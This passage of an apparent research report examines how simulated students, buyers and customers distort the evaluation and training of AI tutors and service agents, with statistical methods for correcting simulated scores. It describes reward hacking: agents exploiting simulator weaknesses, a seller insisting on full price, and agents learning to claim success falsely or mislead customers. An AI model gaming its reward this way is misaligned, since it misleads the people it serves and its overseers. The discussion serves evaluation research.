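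Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a mathematics tutor with a reward that combined the simulated student's success with a penalty for giving away answers. In the trial, GPT Tutor's instructions served much the same purpose as the penalty, and the exam results support including one. The results give less support to rewarding the simulated student's success, because GPT Tutor greatly increased assisted success without increasing unassisted success.

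The exam took place within the same 90-minute session, so it measured what students could do unaided a few minutes later, not what they remembered over time. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, lists the lack of longer-term measures as a limitation, along with the single school and subject. He quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", which leaves open whether a better tutor could improve exam results.

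### What was left a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran one of the few randomized experiments with a delayed test. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account, and the other half banned it. Without help, all students then took a test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay.

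| | Control group's average | Gain with access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after learning | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) |

Here the early and late results agree in direction. Measured in points, 54% of the gain lasted, and measured in standard deviations, 75% did. The figures differ because scores on the first test were more spread out, probably in part because it had five questions and the second had ten. Luck affects scores more on a short test, which makes any given gain look smaller in standard deviations. The share that lasted is therefore probably closer to half than to three quarters, but it is imprecise. Contractor and Reyes had estimated the gain after a week at 5.1 points in a July 2026 draft of the same paper.

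The essay results show why it matters whether the person is working alone. Essays that students wrote with access to AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's, but a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-written. The score therefore mixed what the students had learned with what ChatGPT had written for them. A week later, the flagged text was gone and the essays still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, so at least part of the early advantage was probably learning.

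These students had an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards, much like GPT Base, and they still learned more. One likely reason is that more than half asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, whereas the Turkish students mostly asked for answers. In the Middlebury study, students who had AI do the work for them handed in better essays in the first session, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students who used it as a tutor kept a positive difference on both tests. However, students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of users, about seven students, had it do the work for them. The July draft had put 32% of users in that group, so the classification is also unstable.

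Students could stop before the 35 minutes ended, but both groups spent about the same time learning, probably because the laboratory offered little else to do. In ordinary coursework, students may use AI to finish sooner, and so learn less overall even if they learn more per minute. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

### Other evidence on lasting effects

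Contractor and Reyes compare their result with other randomized experiments and identify two that measured retention. Both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations, one on a test of cover-letter writing after 24 hours and the other on a programming task after a week. Contractor and Reyes also cite two studies that found losses. In one, by Strömberg and colleagues, AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, with the losses concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and scored highly on it. In the other, by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

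People also keep some of the gains they make at work with AI when they no longer have it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) had participants do a task with an AI assistant, then a follow-up exercise on their own. It found that part of their improvement carried over, and it found no harm on average. The carry-over was modest but statistically significant among people with less education.

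*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) has the longest delay, at seven weeks. Undergraduates first attempted problems with an AI system that adapted to them, then received instruction and took a test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three follow-ups: spaced recall practice adapted to the student, spaced recall practice on a fixed schedule, or self-directed study with AI support. After seven weeks, how much students remembered depended on how this follow-up was structured. Everyone had the same first session, so the study doesn't show what that session contributed. It does show a limit of any score given at the end of one conversation, because students with the same score can later remember different amounts depending on what they do next.

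Longer-term evidence comes from records rather than trials. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with ones it can't, using supervised tests where students had no access to AI. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on the AI-solvable problems fell by 25% relative to the others, which would lower a 70% success rate to about 64%. The 95% interval is wide, from a fall of 2% to one of 44%. A general decline in students' ability can't explain the relative fall, but another change that affected only the AI-solvable problems could, such as teachers spending less time on them, although the researchers favour a causal reading.

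Delayed tests are rare partly because they are slow. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but it measured only immediate learning. It explains that AI tutors can become outdated before a long study is ready to publish, and that following a large sample costs more.

### How a deal feels and what happens next

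In bargaining, the closest equivalent of the later exam is the next negotiation with the same person. For *What Do People Value When They Negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators what they valued in a negotiation. The answers fell into four groups: feelings about the terms of the deal, oneself (such as not having lost face), the fairness of the process, and the relationship with the other side. The researchers built a questionnaire to measure these feelings, which they called subjective value. Subjective value predicted people's decisions about future negotiations better than the economic result did.

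Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The Objective Value of Subjective Value*, tested whether those feelings have economic consequences by having people negotiate in two rounds. People who reported higher subjective value after the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after adjustment for first-round earnings. Subjective value also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again, while first-round earnings did not.

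*Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) surveyed people who had negotiated real job offers. Those who felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes.

These studies don't establish that satisfaction with one negotiation improves results in the next, because satisfaction wasn't randomly assigned. Someone with an easy manner may both enjoy a first negotiation and do well in a second, and adjusting for first-round earnings doesn't rule this out. All the negotiators were also people, and people may hold a grudge more or less readily against a person than against a program.

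Scoring sales agents on a single sale can favor one that earns the seller less over time. In a made-up example, a tough agent earns $30 per sale, and after each purchase 20% of buyers return for another. A milder agent earns $24 per sale, and 50% return. Counting all later purchases, each new buyer is worth 30 / (1 − 0.2) = $37.50 with the tough agent and 24 / (1 − 0.5) = $48 with the milder one.

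Evidence from AI negotiators doesn't show what people do after the conversation ends. Chawla and colleagues found that people were more satisfied after bargaining with fair agents, but each person took part only once. Participants in such games divide points or agree on a price that nobody has to pay, so the games can't show whether people would have kept to the deal.

### Customers who have to write again

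For customer service, the natural delayed outcome is repeat contact, when a customer comes back with a problem that the first conversation supposedly solved. The comparisons of simulated and real customers on τ-bench couldn't measure repeat contact, because their participants had no real orders to return or flights to change. But Zhou and colleagues' participants often called the agent successful when it had failed the database check. Where the check was right, a customer with a real problem would have left satisfied and had to write again later.

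The live tests at Nubank counted sessions that customers completed without asking for a human, and measured customer satisfaction. Neither measure includes whether a customer contacted the bank again about the same card. The session count also includes customers who gave up or wrongly believed that their card was on its way. Companies can check for this by linking each conversation in their records to any later one on the same subject, which is cheaper than following up with students. It is unknown how common the problem is among conversations that an automatic score counts as successful.

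### Predicting the late result from early ones

Waiting a year for every result would make it nearly impossible to improve an agent. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and colleagues (2019) propose a shortcut that uses two datasets. The older one contains both early measures, such as practice scores, and the late outcome, such as an exam result. The other comes from a new experiment and has only the early measures so far.

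The researcher first uses the older data to estimate the average late outcome for people with given early measures and a given background:

index = average late outcome, given the early measures and background

Researchers then calculate this index for everyone in the new experiment and compare the two groups' averages. The difference estimates the effect on the late outcome. Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, so that two people with the same early measures and background would on average end up the same whichever treatment they had. The relation between early and late results must also be the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

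The method worked well for a job-training programme in California. Athey and colleagues show that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. Early and late employment are the same kind of measure, so the programme plausibly affects later employment through early employment.

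Success during a tutoring session is riskier. Suppose a school has records from a tutor that only gives hints. Students attempted ten problems, and each one they solved was worth about five points on the exam:

exam score = 20 + 5 × problems answered correctly

The school then tries a tutor that gives the answer to any student who asks.

| | Tutor that gives hints | Tutor that gives answers |
|---|---|---|
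| Problems answered correctly | 6 | 9 |
| Problems the student solved unaided or with hints | 6 | 3 |
| Exam score that the index predicts | 50 | 65 |
| Actual exam score | 50 | 35 |

The index predicts a gain of 15 points, but the students lose 15. The formula was right for the old tutor because a correct answer always meant that the student had done the work. The first assumption fails for the new tutor, which changes how students learn but not what a correct answer looks like.

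The index would predict 35 if it also included, with the right weight, the number of problems students solved without being told the answer. The school can't estimate that weight from the old records, because under the old tutor this number always equaled the number of correct answers, so their effects on exam results can't be separated. The school needs records in which some students copied.

The Turkish trial is a real example of the same failure. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, so any index that uses higher practice scores to predict better exam results would have predicted a gain. It would have predicted a gain more than two and a half times as large for GPT Tutor, but the trial found practically no exam gain.

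An unaided test straight after the conversation should be a much better early measure, because a student can't pass it by copying. At Middlebury, it correctly predicted the direction of the result a week later. It can still fail if two tutors' students score equally well on it but one group remembers less a month later. The second assumption may fail too. If the students in the old records had regular recall practice after their sessions and the new students don't, Akgun and Toker's result suggests that the new students would do worse later, even with the same early score.

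### Can a simulator supply the later effect?

*The Imperfect Learner* (2025) says that existing simulations typically model students at a single point in time, without capturing how understanding develops. StudentSim has the same limit. Each guided example that Yang and colleagues used to train it ends with the corrected answer to the problem the student had just got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the student could solve a similar problem the next day. The chess tutor's reward likewise measured nothing beyond the next move.

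A developer could add forgetting to a simulator, most simply by removing a fixed share of what the student had learned, but this would not change which tutor scores higher. Suppose tutor A raises the simulated student's immediate score by 20 points and tutor B by 10. If the student forgets half of everything, the gains after a month are 10 and 5, and training would still favour tutor A. But if real students keep a quarter of what they learn from tutor A and 80% of what they learn from tutor B, the real gains are 5 and 8, so tutor B is better.

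To get that right, the developer would have to make the simulator's forgetting depend on how the tutor taught, and would need delayed tests of real students taught in different ways to estimate that effect. Adak and colleagues warn that an unrealistic learning speed in a simulator can bias both the tutor trained on it and the tutor's score. A made-up rate of forgetting would carry the same risk.

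Once developers have those delayed test results, they can fit a surrogate index to them directly, without simulating a student's memory. The index can score both real and simulated conversations, but its scores for simulated ones include the simulator's errors as well as its own. It also has to be refitted from time to time, because the students in the follow-up data learned from older tutors, and a new tutor may teach in a way none of them experienced.

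## Statistical checks on a simulated outcome used as a reward

A developer may have many thousands of conversations with a simulator, which give a precise estimate that may be wrong, and a few hundred with people, which measure the right outcome but are too few for a precise estimate. Statistical methods can combine the two samples. These methods measure the outcome of interest on a sample of the agent's own conversations, whereas the surrogate index predicts it from older data.

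### Correcting a simulated score

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average from a large set of cases that have only a prediction and a small set that have both a prediction and the true outcome. For a customer-service agent, a case is a customer's request. The prediction is the agent's result with a simulated customer who makes that request, and the true outcome is its result with a person who makes it. The estimate is:

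estimate = simulated average over the large set + average of (human result − simulated result) over the paired cases

Suppose the agent succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated conversations, each about a different request. On another 300 requests, it succeeds with 64% of people and 78% of simulated customers. The correction is 64 − 78 = −14 points, so the estimate is 78 − 14 = 64%. If the agent had succeeded with 80% of simulated customers on the 300 requests, those requests would probably have been a little easier than usual, and the estimate would drop to 78 + (64 − 80) = 62%. The method requires no assumption about the simulator's accuracy, because the paired cases remove its average error.

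The standard error, the typical size of the error that chance causes, follows from:

(standard error)² = variance of (human − simulated) / 300 + variance of simulated / 10,000

With the 300 people alone, the standard error is 0.028, and the 95% interval extends about 5.4 points either side of the estimate. Adding the simulated results can narrow or widen that interval, depending on how closely simulated and human results on the same request correlate.

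| Correlation between paired results | Standard error with the correction | Standard error with the best weight | People needed without a simulator to match the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 329 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 396 |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 572 |
| 0.8 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 792 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the correction is less precise than ignoring the simulator, because subtracting a weakly related result adds that result's own randomness. In this example, the simulator helps only above a correlation of about 0.44. The 14-point gap does not affect this threshold, because the correction depends on whether the simulator fails on the same requests as people do, not on whether its average is right. A simulator that meets this condition can be very useful even if it is far too easy on every customer.

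The third column uses an improvement from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. They multiply the simulated part by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average over the large set − simulated average over the paired cases)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the smallest standard error. At a correlation of 0.3 that weight is about 0.34. If the simulated outcomes don't correlate with the human ones, the best weight is 0, so the estimate with the best weight is essentially never less precise than the human average alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same weighted estimate to examine how much human judging an automatic score can save.

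The correlation of 0.8 in the last row of the table is hard to reach. Two pass-or-fail results with success rates of 78% and 64% can't correlate above 0.71, so reaching 0.8 requires a graded simulated score, such as the share of successes over several simulated attempts at each request. Even a perfect simulator may not reach 0.8. If the true success rates of different requests were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the simulator had exactly the right rate for each, one simulated conversation would correlate with one human conversation at only 0.33, because chance affects both. Averaging many simulated attempts would raise this to 0.58 at most, which would make 300 people about as informative as 440.

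At Dou and colleagues' prices, 10,000 simulated conversations could cost up to $3,300, as much as the 300 human ones. If the simulated and human outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the simulated conversations add as much precision as 29 more people, who would have cost about $320. At 0.8, they add as much as 492 more people, who would have cost about $5,400. It is therefore worth checking the correlation on the first hundred or so pairs before running the rest.

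Comparing two versions of an agent takes more data than evaluating one, because each version needs its own human sample. With 300 people per version and no simulator, a developer would usually detect only a difference of 11 points or more. Adding a simulator whose outcomes correlate at 0.8 with the human outcomes would lower this to about 7 points.

### Why the correction expires when training resumes

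The 300 people talked to one version of the agent. Suppose further training raises its simulated success from 78% to 88%. The old 14-point correction would put success with people at 74%. But if the gain came from a habit that works only on simulated customers, success with people is still 64% and the correction should be 24 points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues assume that the paired cases and the larger set come from the same source. A new policy breaks this assumption because it leads to conversations that the paired cases don't cover. The old correction will also usually be too small, because training favours behaviour that the simulator overrates, as it did with the seller who learned to insist on the full price. The developer needs new paired conversations whenever the policy has changed enough to matter.

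If a developer fine-tunes the simulator on the 300 human conversations and then measures its error on the same 300, the error will look smaller than it is elsewhere. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions come from a model built independently of the data used to correct it. The simple remedy is to fine-tune on one half of the conversations and correct with the other. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses all the conversations for both steps by training several versions of the model, each without one part of the data, and correcting each version on the part it has not seen. This gave consistently more precise results than setting data aside for training.

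### Checking the order of agents

A developer who wants to choose between agents needs the simulator to rank them correctly, and testing this requires human data on more than one agent. Robotics researchers have the most experience with such tests. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine navigation programs in simulation, then ran each one on a real robot that had to find its way around cardboard obstacles in a laboratory. They also scanned the laboratory into the simulator and repeated the same routes. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

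They then calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. For the success rate it was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order in simulation. One cause was that a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, while the real robot stopped. The programs had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. The researchers tried the simulator with and without sliding and with different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting differed from the original only in having sliding switched off. This raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.88 and reduced the number of reversed pairs to 5.

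This is a good model for conversational agents, since a simulated buyer who agrees to anything has much the same flaw as a simulated wall that lets robots slide past. But the improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the simulator's settings to maximize the correlation on the same nine programs. With only nine programs, the correlation of 0.84 is also imprecise, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

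Kadian and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only how the agents rank in simulation and in reality. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot control programs, the Pearson correlation can be unstable when the programs have similar real success rates, and rank correlation better reflects whether a developer would choose the right one. Neither measures how much worse a wrong choice performs, so researchers use the mean maximum rank violation for this. *SimFoundry* (2026) calculates it by finding, for each agent, every other agent that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, taking the largest real difference in score among those pairs, and averaging the results over all the agents.

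The four hypothetical service agents from the start of the report show what these measures can miss. Agents A, B and C rank the same with the simulator and with customers, and both correlations are 1 or very close to it. Adding the version of agent C trained against the simulator lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.35 and the rank correlation to 0.40, and raises the mean maximum rank violation from 0 to almost 13 points. A developer who intends to train against a simulator therefore needs to include agents already trained against it in the check.

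A correlation also depends on which tasks are included. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success for one group of robot tasks, but 0.74 over all its tasks. In one task, the robot placed a spoon in a bowl every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation, but did it in different ways. A change to the program could therefore affect one score and not the other, even though the two were similar. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks, and much less certain results for opening and closing things, where it had fewer real tasks.

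### How many people a simulation is worth

Prediction-powered inference needs human results for the agent being evaluated. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses the case where people have answered similar questions but have not yet been asked the new one.

Running more simulations gives false precision because it narrows the confidence interval without correcting the simulator's error. A 95% interval based on 10,000 simulated conversations at 78% runs from about 77% to 79%, well above the 64% for people. With only 33 simulated conversations, the interval would run from 64% to 92% and just include the rate for people.

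Huang and colleagues choose the number of simulated answers, k, using old questions that already have human results. For each question, they build an interval from the first k simulated answers, widen it by a fixed factor, and check whether it contains the human average. For a 95% interval, they raise k until the intervals miss the human average in more than 2.5% of questions. For yes-or-no answers, the resulting k estimates how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. In tests on a survey of social opinions and on educational test questions, this number varied considerably between models and subject areas.

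Applying this to agents would be expensive. The calibration needs at least 40 old questions to allow even one miss within the 2.5% limit. If each question were a type of request and 50 people tried each type, it would take 2,000 human conversations, or $22,000 at Dou and colleagues' price. The method also widens the interval without moving its centre, so it can indicate that the simulator is biased but doesn't correct the bias. It also relies on the new question resembling the old ones, which again excludes an agent whose behaviour has changed in new ways through training.

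### Simulators faced with an unfamiliar agent

Since training produces unfamiliar behaviour, it is useful to test the simulator with an agent unlike any in its data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a dataset that Google researchers built for this purpose, with more than 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes. The researchers randomly assigned each request to a helpful agent or to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and searched a degraded catalogue. Participants did not know there were two agents. Afterwards, they rated how satisfied and frustrated they had been at every turn.

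The researchers compared three simulators. One was given only instructions, one was also given similar human conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on the transcripts. The two that used human data were given only conversations with the helpful agent. With the bad agent, they still became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, much as people had, while the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) conclude that the simulators based on data are more robust, though imperfect. A program trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones still recognized nearly all of the simulated ones.

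This is encouraging for developers testing new agents, but the bad agent's flaws were obvious, and a language model can probably already predict how people react to poor service. Training against a simulator produces a different kind of unfamiliar agent, one that has learned to get good outcomes from that simulator. A stricter test would use an agent built to exploit people's expected weaknesses, such as a seller that flatters buyers or never lowers its price, and compare its results with people to its results with a simulator built without data on that agent. Meshi and Goldman say that nobody yet knows how faithful a simulator must be for training. They propose to find out by training agents on better simulators and measuring the results in real use.

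### Closer to real behaviour, but closer to real outcomes?

Other recent checks, such as Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index, compare how simulated and real users behave. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares them on eight dimensions, from goals and emotions to spelling mistakes. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* considers such comparisons useful but treats predicting a system's performance with real users as the ultimate measure.

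Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, wrote 7,275 profiles from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each profile gives a simulator commands such as "use filler words to show hesitation", with examples from that person's messages. A language model then judged whether a simulated user matched the real one on five aspects of behaviour. The profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile, so the gain came from the other four aspects, whose average rose from about 7% to 33%.

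The researchers also gave the profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench, where the agent's average success fell by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks. They consider this a more realistic test, but no people took part. The effect ranged from a rise of 7.3 points to a fall of 15.5 across the six models that played the customer. One terse simulated customer left out the instruction not to change other passengers' bookings, and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. Zhu and colleagues note that style often took priority over the task. A real traveller may be terse but presumably wouldn't forget whose flights to cancel, so part of the added difficulty may be artificial.

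An average can also look right even when the simulated users are all alike. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators for this problem. A language model described the user's behaviour in each of 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and in simulated conversations with the same goals. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how real and simulated users were distributed among the groups, using a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical.

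Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing. The comparison can distinguish between leaving out real behaviour and inventing behaviour, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did both. It rarely sent terse messages or gave blunt orders, and it thanked and greeted the assistant far too often. Some of the gap may come from people behaving differently with different assistants, since the real users talked to OpenAI's models and the simulated ones talked to a model from Alibaba. The measure also doesn't include the outcome of the conversation, so it can't show which differences would change an agent's score.

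### Training on a score that is only partly right

Developers who train against a simulator despite these doubts can limit the damage in several ways. The cheapest is to test the agent with people from time to time and stop training when their results no longer improve. For the seller that learned to insist on the full price, about 200 human negotiations before training and another 200 once it insists half the time would usually be enough to show that its gain with people is falling, and would cost about $4,400. Testing several versions also inflates the best result. If five versions are equally good and a developer tests each with 300 people, the best result will on average be about 3 points too high, so the chosen version needs a new test with people.

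Averaging the reward over several simulators takes only extra computing time. It reduces the effect of any one simulator's peculiarities, such as those that made success rates differ between the models playing the customer in Seshadri and colleagues' study, but it can't remove an error that the simulators share. Many simulators behave alike. In Mehri and colleagues' study, 30% of the pairs differed by less than 0.10. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, still about eight times the difference between two sets of real users. Mixing two similar simulators didn't help.

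A more cautious developer can use worst-case training, which rewards the agent for its lowest score across the simulators. The table shows both methods applied to the seller, whose cost is 60, with three simulated buyers.

| | Ask 80 | Insist on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with simulated buyer 1 | 19 | 36 |
| Gain with simulated buyer 2 | 18 | 32 |
| Gain with simulated buyer 3 | 17 | 12 |
| Average of the three | 18 | 26.7 |
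| Lowest of the three | 17 | 12 |
| Gain with real buyers | 18 | 12 |

Averaging favours insisting, because two of the three simulated buyers give in too easily. The worst case favours asking 80, which is also the better choice with real buyers, but only because one simulated buyer refuses as often as people do. If all three gave in too easily, both methods would wrongly favour insisting. A simulator can also be too difficult. If a simulated buyer never buys, the gain is 0 whatever the seller does, so the seller learns nothing. A service agent would likewise learn nothing from Phan and colleagues' simulated customer that refused to identify itself.

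Updating the simulator between rounds of training addresses the cause, because each round adds people's reactions to the agent's current behavior. Three rounds with 300 human conversations each would cost about $9,900, about 7% of the estimated price of training one of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers entirely with people. The developer still needs to keep some of each round's conversations out of the fine-tuning to measure the remaining error. Updating doesn't guarantee progress, because in bargaining each new simulator can have a new weakness that the agent learns to exploit.

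The remaining option is to drop the simulator and learn from people directly. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues trained a spoken dialogue system through live conversations, using callers' ratings as the reward, and had a usable policy after a few hundred dialogues. The system needed few dialogues because it chose among a limited set of moves. A language model that writes its own messages usually needs thousands of conversations, so recent systems that learn from real users, such as Chang and colleagues' router and Schmucker and colleagues' hint system, also choose from a fixed list.

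A company with many customers doesn't have to pay them to talk to its agent, so the main drawback is that some of them get poor service while the agent experiments. The company can limit this by letting the agent try new behaviour in only a small share of conversations and by ruling out some actions, such as large refunds. Training with real people removes the simulator's errors from the replies, but the reward can still be flawed. If the reward is the customer's rating, the agent can learn to claim success without achieving it, and the participants on τ-bench often couldn't tell the difference. An agent rewarded for sales can learn to pressure or mislead real customers. The reward therefore needs to include what happens to people later, such as returned goods, repeat complaints or the score on an exam taken alone.
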